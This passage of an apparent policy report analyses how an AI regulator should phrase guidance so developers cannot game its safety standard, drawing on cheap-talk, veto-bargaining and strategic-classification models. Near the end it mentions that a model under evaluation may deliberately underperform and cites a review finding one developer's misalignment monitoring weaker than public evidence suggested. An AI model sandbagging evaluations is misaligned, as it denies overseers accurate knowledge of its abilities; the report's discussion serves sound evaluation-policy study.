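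Matsuno also asks whether the regulator should say more when its standard is harder to predict, as it probably would be for a new kind of AI model. Greater uncertainty has two opposing effects. It makes very lenient standards more likely, which tempts the developer to aim high, so the regulator has to narrow its ranges. But it also means the true standard is lenient more often, and the ranges for lenient standards are wide anyway. In Matsuno's simulations with bell curves, the share of uncertainty that the regulator removes can fall as uncertainty grows if standards are strict on average, and tends to rise if they are more lenient. A model's novelty alone therefore does not show that its developer needs more precise guidance.

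### Choosing a project that is easier to game

Matsuno sketches an extension in which the developer has two projects instead of one and chooses between them before hearing from the regulator, whose tolerance is 20. The standard for the first project is equally likely to be anywhere from 21 to 63, and the standard for the second anywhere from 30 to 66. Matsuno treats the average standard as the project's economic value, so the second project is better, with a value of 48 compared with 42 for the first. For AI, this would mean that the regulator accepts more risk from the second project because it does more good.

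The possible standards for the second project span 36, less than twice the tolerance, so a single range covers them all. The developer submits at 50, only 2 above the average standard. The standards for the first project span 42, which is slightly too wide for one range, so the regulator splits them into 21–42 and 42–63. The developer submits at 41 or 62, on average 51.5, or 9.5 above the average standard. Because the regulator has to tell the developer more about the first project, the developer earns more from that project and chooses it, even though it is the worse one.

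Neither exact disclosure nor silence would cause this problem here, because the developer would choose the second, better project in both cases. With exact disclosure, it would average 62 on the first project and 68 on the second. With silence, it would average about 41 on the first, after allowing for refusals, and 50 on the second. But a regulator that planned to stay silent would be tempted to change its mind. Once the developer has built the first project, the regulator loses less by guiding the developer than by saying nothing, and the developer can foresee this.

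This is a serious problem for AI because guidance that works well for a finished model could still lead developers to build the wrong models.

### Does an AI regulator resemble an auditor?

An auditor refuses accounts that understate profits as well as accounts that overstate them. An AI regulator has little reason to refuse a model for being too safe, and the regulator in the network test approves anything below 8. In the main example, the developer submits at 8 when the regulator is silent, because a cautious submission is no more likely to pass than a bold one. If the regulator refuses only submissions above X + 1, a cautious submission is more likely to pass, and the developer's best choice falls to 5, which passes five times in eight. Silence then makes the developer more careful, as Calfee and Craswell's theory of uncertain limits would suggest for a veto.

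The five ranges work as before, because the developer's best response to each is the same under either rule. A regulator that doesn't mind excessive caution can be even vaguer. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies a buyer facing a monopolist who doesn't know what the product is worth to her. She accepts any price up to that value, much as the regulator accepts any submission up to its threshold. Disclosure never helps her if she can only reveal her exact value or say nothing, but it can help if she is able to name a true range. When her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, her best ranges are ½ to 1, ¼ to ½, and so on, each half as wide as the one above. The seller charges the lowest value in whichever range she names.

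In the main example, the threshold X + 1 is between 2 and 10, and the same method gives ranges of 5–10, 2.5–5 and 2–2.5. But the buyer always wants a lower price, whereas a regulator that cares about useful products would not want a developer to submit at 5 when it thinks 9 is right, so it should prefer the narrower ranges.

Matsuno also assumes that the developer knows the regulator's tolerance and has no information of its own about the standard, although its evaluations might provide some. When the US government recalled Fable 5, nobody outside the government could have stated its tolerance. Uncertainty about the tolerance can have the same effect as vagueness about the standard. Suppose the regulator announces a standard of exactly 5, and the developer thinks the tolerance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The developer is sure to pass at 5.5 but has only an even chance at 6.5, so it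 submits at 5.5. A regulator whose tolerance is 1.5 can therefore reveal its exact standard without being gamed, at least until some developer tries 6.5 and passes.

The assumption that an applicant submits only once is harder to defend. In Matsuno's example of a factory permit, reapplying is too expensive to be worthwhile. But an AI developer could often add safeguards and try again. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also envisages evaluations during training, which would give the regulator and the developer more chances to learn about each other.

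Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyse repeated proposals to someone with a veto whose preferences the proposer doesn't know. The proposer learns from each refusal. The person with the veto knows this, and may refuse an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. If both sides are patient, either can get the better outcome. Sometimes the proposer starts with a high proposal and quickly lowers it, and the other side gets nearly what it wants unless its preferences are extreme.

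The developer can do better by starting low. Suppose it would like to release at 10, no release counts as 0, and the regulator's standard is either 4 or 7. The regulator prefers a submission to no release if the submission is closer to its standard than 0 is. The developer first submits just below 4. A regulator with a standard of 4 approves. A regulator with a standard of 7 refuses, because it expects the developer to submit at 10 next, and 10 is slightly closer to 7. The refusal reveals the regulator's standard, so the developer submits at 10 and passes. This beats submitting at 8, which either regulator would approve, if the developer thinks a standard of 7 is more than twice as likely as a standard of 4.

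Vague guidance can't prevent this, because the developer learns from the refusals. A fee or waiting period for resubmission would bring the situation closer to Matsuno's, but it would also delay developers that made an honest mistake.

Matsuno also puts all risk on one scale, while a real regulator might judge hacking, biological weapons and loss of control separately. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think vagueness can work in other settings, although its clearest example also has only one dimension. In that example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above deserve to pass. Each point an applicant adds to their score lowers their utility by 1, and passing raises it by 1. If the evaluator publishes its pass mark, the best mark it can choose is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above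 then raises their score to 2 and passes, so the evaluator judges only 55% of applicants correctly.

Suppose instead that applicants think the pass mark is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, and the evaluator confirms only that it is one of the two. Applicants below 1.9 don't find it worth going to 2, so they fail. Those at 1.9 or above do, and the evaluator judges everyone correctly. This works because most applicants expect the wrong pass mark, and they would probably stop expecting it after the first set of results.

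Cohen and colleagues prove that even with two dimensions, the work needed to find the applicant's best response can grow exponentially with the number of rules the applicant thinks possible. The work stays manageable if there are few dimensions and each rule is a simple weighted sum with a cutoff. If a developer can't work out its best response to a vague message, the regulator can't predict that response either, and so can't tell how vague to be.

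A regulator could keep the problem simpler by giving a separate range for each risk and rejecting the model if it fails on any one of them. A developer that gambled on one risk could then lose the whole release, so it would have more reason to play safe on all of them.

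## Would developers believe a regulator that is free to mislead?

Matsuno's five ranges work only if the regulator can't lie, but officials can, and sometimes they would gain from it. In the main example, a regulator with a standard of 2.7 should say "2.6 to 4.2", and the developer then submits at 3.6. If the regulator says "1 to 2.6" instead, the developer submits at 2, which is closer to what the regulator wants. The regulator has a reason to lie this way about 10% of the time, when its standard is just above the bottom of any range except the lowest. Developers who expect this will stop believing the ranges.

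Economists call communication cheap talk if the sender can make it without expense or penalty and it need not be true. A developer should believe it only if the regulator has no reason to mislead. Cheap talk can still convey a range, as truthful disclosure does, but the reason for the vagueness is often quite different.

### Advice without a veto

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the standard theory of cheap talk. The sender in its model has information but no veto, much like the UK's AI Security Institute. Suppose the institute has tested a model, and the developer must decide how strong to make the safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the institute knows the best level for the developer, m, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The institute wants a higher level, m + b, because it also cares about victims whom the developer wouldn't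 have to compensate. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level the developer chooses and the level that side wants.

If the developer believed exact statements, the institute would add b to each one. The developer would learn to subtract b, the institute would add more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A range can survive because the next one up would make the developer overshoot. With b = 0.05, the institute can use at most three:

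| The institute says m is between | The developer sets safeguards at |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

If m is 0.13, the institute wants 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so it is indifferent between the first two messages. Below that point it prefers the first message, and above it the second. For this to hold at every boundary, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. N ranges therefore need more than 2N(N − 1)b of the scale, and they fit only if

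2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three ranges fit. If b falls to 0.01, up to seven fit. If b is 0.25 or more, only one fits, and the institute's advice conveys no information.

The institute would like to be more precise. Its average loss is about 0.018 with three ranges, but would be only 0.0025 if it could prove the exact value of m. It stays vague because nobody would believe a more precise statement. Matsuno points out that a regulator with a veto has a different reason to be vague, which is that precision invites gaming.

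### Talk backed by a veto

Matsuno finds that a regulator with a veto can still guide the developer when nothing stops it from lying. In the main example, the regulator can announce one of four ranges (1–3, 3–5, 5–7 or 7–9). The developer submits at the middle of the range it hears, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the regulator cannot bring the submission closer to its standard by lying. The regulator's average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the five truthful ranges and 0.83 for silence. Vague guidance therefore keeps most of its benefit without a rule against lying.

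That result depends on the regulator having the same tolerance whatever its standard is. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, studies a case in which cheap talk conveys less. The holder of the veto speaks first, the other side makes a proposal, and a veto leaves the status quo in place. For AI, the status quo is no release, with no risk and no benefit. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) shows that a vetoer whose loss is the squared distance from its ideal prefers any proposal up to twice that ideal to a status quo of zero. A regulator with a standard of 4 would accept up to 8, and one with a standard of 1 only up to 2.

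Suppose an unrestricted model takes over ten of the forty simulated networks, and the developer wants to release it unchanged. The regulator's standard is equally likely to be 1, 4, 6 or 10. If the regulator says nothing, the developer does best by submitting at 8, which passes unless the standard is 1. If the regulator can speak and its standard is 10, it tells the developer to go ahead, and the developer submits at 10. Otherwise it threatens a veto, and the developer submits at 8. A regulator with a standard of 6 is bluffing, because it would accept 10 but makes the threat to get 8, which it prefers. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, explain Matthews's theory with a similar bluff by a US president.

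Matthews proves that talk can lead to at most two different proposals, the proposer's favourite and a compromise, and that only the compromise is ever vetoed. To see why there can't be a third, suppose the regulator could get submissions of 5, 8 or 10, depending on what it said. A regulator that would accept either 5 or 8 would ask for 8 only if its standard was above 6.5. But a regulator with such a standard would accept anything up to 13, so a developer that heard the request for 8 would submit at 10 instead.

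Bringing the two sides' interests closer together doesn't necessarily let the regulator communicate more. It allows more ranges in Sobel and Crawford's model, but Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information*, find that a legislator can convey only whether he will compromise or fight, however close his position is to the proposer's. Matthews's version may suit AI better than a fixed tolerance, since the regulator should lose more by refusing a very useful model than a marginal one. If so, a regulator whose word is only cheap talk can say little more than "go ahead" or "I might refuse". Even "go ahead" is useful only if developers think the regulator might really accept the unrestricted model.

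Crude threats can still matter. Cameron and colleagues examined 443 US bills from 1945 to 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them, and Congress made concessions on 73 of those. Congress might have made some of these changes anyway, and the data leave out bills that never passed, but the pattern fits Matthews's theory better than a rival theory in which presidents bind themselves with public pledges.

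### Does the regulator mind too much caution?

A regulator can guide developers by cheap talk, where it is free to mislead, only if it dislikes excessive caution as well as excessive risk. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that the regulator has one ideal level of risk and is worse off the further a submission is from it in either direction. Matsuno contrasts this with the buyer in Ali, Lewis and Vasserman's model, and in a similar one by Glode, Opp and Zhang. If those buyers were free to mislead, they would all claim to value the product as little as possible, and the seller would ignore them. Similarly, a regulator that always wants less risk will always claim the strictest standard, so developers will learn nothing from its claim.

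Many regulators are probably in between. Suppose the regulator in the main example minds a submission that is two units too cautious only as much as one that is one unit too risky. The four ranges then give it a reason to lie. If its standard is 3.2, the honest message "3–5" leads to a submission of 4, which is 0.8 too risky. The false message "1–3" leads to a submission of 2, which is 1.2 too cautious, and the regulator minds that less. The table shows the most that such a regulator can say without giving itself a reason to lie, if it refuses only submissions that are too risky.

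| Excess caution that is as bad as one unit of excess risk | Credible ranges | Developer submits at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1–3, 3–5, 5–7, 7–9 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| 2 units | 1–5, 5–8, 8–9 | 3, 6 or 9 |
| 3 units | 1–7, 7–9 | 4 or 8 |
| 4 units or more | None | 5 |

Talk therefore breaks down well before the regulator stops caring about useful products altogether. At four to one, it might as well be silent.

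How much developers can believe an AI safety regulator depends partly on why it tolerates anything above its standard. In the network example, the reasons were delay to useful work and the risk of a lawsuit. If the regulator mainly worries about delay, it should also dislike a model so restricted that security workers can't use it, and developers can believe a good deal of what it says. If it mainly fears a lawsuit, it would welcome a submission at zero, so it would describe its standard as stricter than it is, and developers would be right to discount what it says.

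A body that the public blames for disasters, but not for products that never appear, will tend towards the second kind, especially if it has "safety" in its name. But the US government has reasons to want capable American models in use, and it let Fable 5 return after nineteen days. China's limit on needless refusals shows that officials can write criteria that penalize excessive caution. An AI regulator could similarly measure how often a model's safeguards block legitimate work and count a high rate against approval. This would make its other statements more believable if it enforced the limit.

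### What could bind the regulator to its word?

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories of communication assume either that the sender can't lie or that lying carries no penalty. An AI regulator would probably face some penalty, which may not need to be large to keep it honest. With Matsuno's five ranges, the most the regulator can gain from a false message is 0.64, about two-thirds of its loss from a refusal. Any penalty larger than that gain would deter lying if officials were sure to face it.

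Matsuno justifies the assumption of truthfulness by noting that an auditor who knowingly gives a client false information risks punishment from regulators. Nobody automatically punishes a regulator for misleading developers. A statute could forbid officials to mislead developers about the approval criteria, and a court or an inspector could enforce it.

Catching a breach is harder, because the regulator's decisions don't reveal the most tempting lie. Suppose the regulator in the network example says "two to six", and the developer submits at five, which should always pass. If the regulator refuses, the developer can show a court that something is wrong. But if the true standard was eight, the regulator approves the model, and the developer never learns that it could have submitted at eleven. Judicial review of refusals would catch a regulator that was stricter than it said, but not one that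 was more lenient. To catch the second kind, the court needs a record of the standard from before the conversation. The published hash described earlier would help, because it would stop officials from rewriting that record afterwards.

If the regulator publishes its list of ranges and later reveals which one it gave each applicant, outsiders can also check whether it always names the strictest. With five equally likely ranges, the chance that an honest regulator would name the strictest one five times in a row is about 1 in 3,000. But nobody knows how often a strict standard is right for new AI models, so a run of strict answers could mean that the models were dangerous. Published guidance also binds a regulator more firmly if the law requires it to approve any model that complies, but the regulator would then lose some freedom to respond to a danger it discovered during testing.

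Reputation could make a regulator's statements credible without a new law. A few large developers would apply repeatedly, and one of them would eventually submit a model above the supposed limit. If the model passed, developers would discount the regulator's next warning. To keep its threats credible, a regulator might refuse a model it would otherwise accept. But Cameron and colleagues estimate that in 53% of cases in which a US president had threatened a veto, he signed the bill after Congress had met only some of his objections. Reputation is also weak when officials change often, or when statements are private, as in the US government's talks with Anthropic, because other developers then have little basis for checking the regulator's word.

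Repeated conversations can help an adviser that wants to reveal more. Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013) show that cheap talk over several rounds can reveal everything the sender knows, which is impossible in a single round. To do this, the sender can't stick to messages that each cover a simple range, and must sometimes group very different possibilities together. This result may be more useful to a body like the UK institute than to a regulator with a veto, which doesn't want to reveal everything.

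The developer also has an option that doesn't require it to believe the regulator. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden model a proposer who offers a menu instead of a single proposal, and a veto holder who picks one option or refuses them all. Both sides do at least as well as with a single proposal when the menu runs from a compromise up to the proposer's favourite. An AI developer could submit one model with several levels of safeguards, scoring from eight to ten on the network test, and let the regulator choose. A regulator with a standard of nine would then choose the version that scores nine. However, it would have to test every version, and the developer would learn from its choice what to aim for next time.

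## What changes when developers run their own evaluations?

So far the developer has learned about the regulator's standard only from the regulator. But frontier developers test their models long before anyone else sees them, and a developer could build forty simulated networks of its own.

The developer could learn from the results what the regulator will accept. The regulator in the network example chose four takeovers by considering how well real companies defend themselves, and a developer with good security staff can do the same. The developer could also learn how dangerous its model is. It might find that one copy of the model takes over few networks but that ten copies working together, which the regulator never tests, take over many.

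If a developer's own evaluations let it work out the regulator's standard, strategic vagueness fails, because announcing a range can't hide a standard the developer already knows. The developer may instead come to understand the danger better than the regulator does. It then becomes the expert, and the regulator needs its information at least as much as it needs the regulator's.

### A private estimate of the standard

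In an extension of the auditing model, Matsuno gives the client some private information. In AI terms, the developer has its own estimate of the regulator's standard before the regulator speaks. The estimate is exactly right with probability ρ, the signal precision, and is otherwise a random draw from the possible standards. The developer can't tell which it has, and the regulator doesn't see the estimate.

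The regulator's message lets the developer check. If the range it hears doesn't contain its estimate, the estimate must be noise, and the developer behaves as if it had none. If the range does contain the estimate, the probability that the estimate is right rises from ρ to

w = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)P],

where P is the chance that pure noise would have landed in the range.

In the main example (X from 1 to 9, π = 1), suppose the developer's estimate is right 15% of the time. If the developer hears a range 1.6 wide that contains its estimate, it raises the chance that the estimate is right to 47%. If the range is half as wide and still contains the estimate, the chance rises to 64%.

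The regulator can always stop a developer with no estimate from gambling by naming a narrower range. But if the developer has an estimate, a narrower range also makes it trust that estimate more, so it becomes more willing to bet on it. The regulator must then narrow the range again, which strengthens the developer's trust further and creates a feedback loop.

In this example, the earlier limit on the width of a range, b − a ≤ a + π, becomes

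b − a ≤ a + π − ρW/(1 − ρ),

where W is the distance between the lowest and highest possible standards, here 8. The new term stays the same however narrow the range is, because halving the width doubles the odds that an estimate inside it is right. If the new term is larger than a + π, no range is narrow enough, and the regulator can be sure of an acceptable submission only by announcing the exact standard.

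This problem affects the strictest standards first. For a range that starts at 1, a + π is 2, and the new term reaches 2 when ρ is 0.2. The regulator has a vague message that secures approval for every possible standard only when the precision ρ is below 0.2. By the same formula, if the estimate is right 30% of the time, a vague message can secure approval only for standards above about 2.4. At 50%, the standard has to be above 7, and from about 56%, no vague message secures approval.

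A regulator that can prevent every refusal may still do better by allowing a few. When the developer's estimate has a precision of 0.15, preventing them all takes six ranges: 1 to 1.59, 1.59 to 2.76, and four equal ranges above that. The regulator's average loss is then 0.28. If it ignores the estimate and keeps the original five equal ranges, its average loss is 0.27. With those five ranges, the developer gambles only when it hears the lowest one, "1 to 2.6", and its estimate lies inside. It then submits at up to 2.5 instead of the safe 2, and the regulator refuses about one submission in a hundred. The six ranges prevent those refusals, but they reveal too much to developers whose estimates are worthless, who are far more common. An occasional refusal therefore doesn't show that the regulator's guidance was too vague.

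Matsuno also assumes that the regulator speaks only once. If it could speak again after seeing a draft submission, it would want to be vague at first and then give details only to developers whose bold drafts showed that they knew something.

A real developer's estimate is more likely to be roughly right than either perfect or worthless, though assuming one of those extremes simplifies the mathematics. Suppose the developer hears "2.6 to 4.2" from the regulator and already knows that the standard is above 3.4. It can submit at 4.4 instead of 3.6 and still be sure to pass. The regulator refuses no submissions, so it gets no sign that its guidance is working less well than it should.

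### What is it worth to reconstruct the standard?

A developer needs staff, computing and time to make its estimate. How much of these it is willing to use depends on what the regulator has already told it. The table, calculated for this report from Matsuno's main example, shows the averages for a developer that learns nothing, something or everything about the standard on its own.

| What the developer finds out | Developer's earnings if the regulator is silent | Developer's earnings if the regulator uses five ranges | Regulator's loss if silent | Regulator's loss with five ranges |
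|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Which fifth of the scale contains the standard | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Which tenth of the scale contains it | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| The exact standard | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Learning the exact standard is worth 4 to the developer if the regulator has said nothing, but only 0.8 if the regulator has named one of five ranges. Once the developer knows the standard, the regulator loses 1 regardless of what it said.

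Suppose reconstructing the standard costs the developer 2. If the regulator is silent, the developer has enough to gain to do so, and the regulator's loss rises from 0.83 to 1. If the regulator has named a range, the developer has too little to gain from reconstructing the standard, and the loss stays at 0.25.

The gap is smaller if the regulator refuses only submissions that are too risky, as an AI regulator probably would. A developer told nothing then becomes more cautious and earns about 3.1. Learning the exact standard is worth 2.9 to that developer, still more than three times what it is worth to one that has already been told a range.

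The middle rows complicate the case against silence. If the regulator is silent and a developer can work out the standard only to the nearest fifth of the scale, the regulator's loss is 0.25, the same as if it had named that range itself. The regulator would be happy for developers to stop there, but it can't make them, and going from a rough estimate to the exact number is worth another 0.8 whether or not the regulator named a range. The case for naming a range is therefore strongest when most of the cost of research comes at the start. That seems likely for AI evaluations, because a developer that has already hired the staff and built the networks can refine its estimate fairly cheaply.

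Silence also favours large companies. Under silence, a developer that can't afford to reconstruct the standard earns 2, compared with 6 (before costs) for a rival that can. With five ranges, the developer earns 5.2, and the rival's figure is still 6.

### Learning a hidden rule from examples

Developers may not need to copy the test if they can study which models passed and which failed. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification: an evaluator uses a rule to sort applicants, who can alter their data to get a better result. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider applicants who can't see the rule but try to learn and game it. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra errors an evaluator makes by hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming. They also give a condition under which hiding the rule increases errors, and they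 recommend publishing it in that case. According to Cohen and colleagues, the 2021 paper was the first to show that hiding the rule can increase errors in this setting.

A variant of the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues shows how secrecy can backfire. As before, scores run from 0 to 2, and the burden on an applicant of adding a point equals the benefit of passing, but now everyone at 1 or above deserves to pass. The evaluator expects applicants to inflate their scores by up to a point, so it sets the pass mark at 2.

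If the evaluator publishes the pass mark of 2, only the applicants who deserve to pass raise their scores to 2, and all of them do, so the evaluator makes no mistakes. If it hides the mark and applicants infer from past results that it is 1.9, nearly everyone who deserves to pass stops just short of 2 and fails, so the evaluator misjudges half of all applicants. If they infer 2.1, only those between 1 and 1.1 give up, and the evaluator misjudges 5% of applicants.

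Secrecy does harm in this example because applicants guess wrong, and in Matsuno's because the developer guesses right, and an AI regulator could face both problems. If it sets a strict secret threshold because it expects gaming, it will refuse developers that game the test slightly less than it expected, including some with acceptable models. It can limit this harm by closely reviewing each refusal, which is easier with a few models a year than with thousands of loan applications.

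Hiding a rule can also cause mistakes over time. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants don't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In one case, this multiplies the upper limit on the evaluator's total mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weights, so the limit is ten times as high when γ is 0.9. Actual mistakes might rise much less. But the situation seems realistic for AI, where a developer might prepare for last year's test after the regulator has replaced it.

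*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the evaluator choose both its rule and how much uncertainty to leave about it, much as Matsuno's regulator chooses a range. Transparency can help the evaluator in this setting, but full disclosure isn't always best.

Applicants also differ in how many examples they see. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Bechavod and others in which people may see only the results of others like themselves, and the resulting differences in what they know lead to unfair decisions. An AI company that applies often, or knows others that do, has a similar advantage. The Chinese company that failed its official review for unclear reasons asked its peers before trying again, which a newcomer may be unable to do.

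### Advice to a developer that has its own tests

Private information also affects whether developers can believe what they hear. Economists have studied this effect mainly for cheap talk by advisers that, like the UK institute, have no veto. In the earlier example, the institute wanted safeguards 0.05 stronger than the developer did, and it could credibly name one of three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or 0.47 to 1.

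*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) uses the same numbers but gives the listener, here the developer, a noisy measurement. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the credible ranges become 0 to 0.09, 0.09 to 0.39, and 0.39 to 1. These ranges are more uneven than those without a measurement, so the developer learns less from them. The developer's average loss is 0.0162, slightly more than the 0.0159 without a measurement. The measurement makes the developer better off only if its standard deviation is below about 0.17. Below about 0.09, the institute can't credibly say anything, but by then the developer barely needs the advice.

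A simpler example from Moreno de Barreda shows why a test can make advice less believable. Suppose the best safeguards are weak (0), medium (½) or strong (1), with equal probability, and the institute wants a level ⅓ higher than the best one. If the developer has no test, the institute will tell the truth when weak safeguards are best. Saying "medium or strong" would lead the developer to choose ¾, which is further than 0 from the ⅓ the institute wants.

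Now suppose the developer has a test that is right 70% of the time. If the institute says "medium or strong" when weak safeguards are enough, the test will usually indicate weak, and the developer will choose ½. Otherwise the test will indicate medium, and the developer will choose 0.65. Both are closer to ⅓ than 0 is, so the institute has a reason to lie. The test has made exaggeration safer for the institute by limiting how far the developer will follow it. The developer therefore ignores the institute, and the developer's average loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071.

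The test also makes the developer's reaction harder to predict, which gives a risk-averse adviser some reason to be more precise. With squared losses, this effect is the weaker of the two, and Moreno de Barreda proves that a precise enough test ends communication, however small the disagreement. An adviser that is much more averse to risk may say more when the listener has a test.

If tests cost money, communication can get even worse, because the developer may pay for a test only after a vague message, which gives the institute another reason to be vague. The developer might gain by promising not to test, but nobody would believe the promise, because a test can only help the developer once it has heard the advice. Such a promise would also be a bad idea for a frontier model, since the test might find a danger that the institute had missed.

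The problem is worse for a yes-or-no decision. Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, study an adviser and a listener who both want the right decision but lean in opposite directions. For AI, the institute might lean towards delaying a release and the developer towards going ahead. The institute's advice matters only when the developer's own evidence points the other way. If both sides' evidence is equally reliable, delay and release are then equally likely to be right, so the institute may as well recommend delay, the option it leans towards. Even the slightest lean makes its advice worthless.

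The developer's decisions can become much less accurate this way. Suppose the institute's tests are right 90% of the time, and each side values getting its preferred decision half as much as getting the right one. A developer with no test follows the institute's advice and is right 90% of the time. By Ishida and Shimizu's condition, the developer can no longer believe the institute once its own test is more than 75% accurate. If its test is 76% accurate, it relies on that test and is right only 76% of the time.

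*Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) describes an exception, in which the listener's own signal may carry no information. The listener therefore also uses the adviser's message to judge how far to trust that signal. The listener reacts less to a true message and more to a false one, which makes lying riskier for the adviser. The developer in Matsuno's model also uses the message to check its estimate, but this hurts the regulator, whose problem is that the developer knows too much.

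The effect also depends on what the developer's information is about. In the models where a test hurts, it usually measures what the adviser already knows. *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission* (Chiba and Hori, 2020) analyzes the case in which each side knows something different. Suppose the right level of safeguards is the product of two independent numbers: the AI model's hacking ability, which the institute has measured, and the access customers will give the model, which the developer can find out. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the institute wants safeguards 1/12 stronger than the developer does.

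If the developer doesn't know how much access its customers will give, the institute can credibly say only whether the model's ability is above or below 1/6. If the developer does know, the cutoff rises to 1/4, which splits the scale more evenly, so the developer learns more. The institute then has less to gain from exaggerating because it can't predict how strongly the developer will react. Under the paper's assumptions, telling the institute about the customers first wouldn't change the best outcome the developer can get. If ability and access were added instead of multiplied, the developer's knowledge would neither help nor hurt communication.

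To inform the regulator, a developer should study what the regulator can't, such as how customers will use the model. Both still have a good safety reason to test the same danger, because either test could be wrong.

### What developers know about the government

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that US developers had little idea what the government would accept. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before it acted against the model, and GPT-5.6 had met OpenAI's own criteria. Both companies knew a lot about their models, but they couldn't predict from this what officials would do. Two cases are too few to estimate ρ, and if the administration had no settled standard, the companies had nothing to estimate.

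Developers' estimates would probably improve under a regulator with a stable standard, even if it published nothing. One reason is that outside evaluators work with more than one organisation. If the regulator relied on a group that a developer also hires, the developer could learn what the regulator cares about from the group's questions and choice of tests. If the group also gave the developer its full findings, the developer could compare them with the regulator's decision and work out much of the reasoning behind it.

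People who change jobs would carry knowledge too. A regulator needs staff who understand frontier models, and many of those staff will have worked for a developer or will do so later. A confidentiality agreement can stop a former official from handing over the forty networks, but it is much less able to stop the official from sharing a sense of which results worried colleagues. That judgment may be what a developer most wants to know.

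Developers can also learn about government tests from published government work. Even a body that hides its methods, like the UK institute, reveals something about its tests with every finding it publishes. CAISI's public reports also revealed some of this until the administration reportedly stopped them. If developers can resubmit after a refusal, they learn more from each refusal.

Classified knowledge is harder to reconstruct. The National Security Agency may know which methods foreign attackers use, which infrastructure is badly defended, and which abilities would help an enemy most. If a standard for cyber risk depends on these facts, a developer could copy the test perfectly and still not know how many takeovers the standard allows. Agencies choose what to share with developers, so they partly control how much of this advantage they give up. They have no such advantage when a standard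 depends on facts that any competent security team can look up.

### Who knows more about the danger?

The auditing model assumes that, after the audit, the client knows nothing relevant that the auditor doesn't. Matsuno contrasts it with a 1991 model by Antle and Nalebuff, in which the client knows more about the firm's performance. Antle and Nalebuff's assumption seems closer to frontier AI. Officials may see an AI model for only a few weeks, while the developer trained it and may have used it internally for months. The developer can also test versions without safety training and has records of what went wrong during development.

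In the dispute over Fable 5, the government may not have known that weaker models could do the same thing until Anthropic tested them. The results were useful evidence, but Anthropic was trying to get its product back online.

But knowing more than the regulator isn't the same as knowing enough. In Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the assumptions behind developers' safety evaluations and argue that developers can't yet justify many of them. Three apply to any test of an existing model, including the network test:

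- **The evaluators have thought of every important way the model could do harm.** A model that is bad at breaking into company networks might be good at tricking employees into letting it in.
- **A model that fails the test can't do the dangerous thing the test stands for.** This is false if real networks have weaknesses that the simulated ones lack.
- **The evaluators have got the model to do its best.** They may not know the most effective techniques, or the model may deliberately underperform.

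Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators can consult experts on likely attackers and give themselves more access to the model than the public will have. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find methods that no human has considered.

Forecasts about the next model need further assumptions. Developers look for warning signs, meaning simpler abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the simpler abilities come first, and early enough for the developer to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show this rigorously. A developer may therefore give a regulator a wrong forecast in good faith.

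That was in late 2024, but similar doubts remain. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

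METR also saw examples that aren't in the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one review of one company, but it shows private evidence can change an expert's opinion of a developer's safeguards. A regulator that relied on published reports could easily set its standard too leniently.

If the developer is the expert on the danger, the theory of cheap talk applies in the other direction, with the developer advising the regulator. The developer wants approval for more risk than the regulator wants to allow, and the regulator has its own tests. By Moreno de Barreda's argument, improving those tests could make the developer's claims less informative. The developer risks less by exaggerating the model's safety if the regulator will use its own results to correct its decision anyway.

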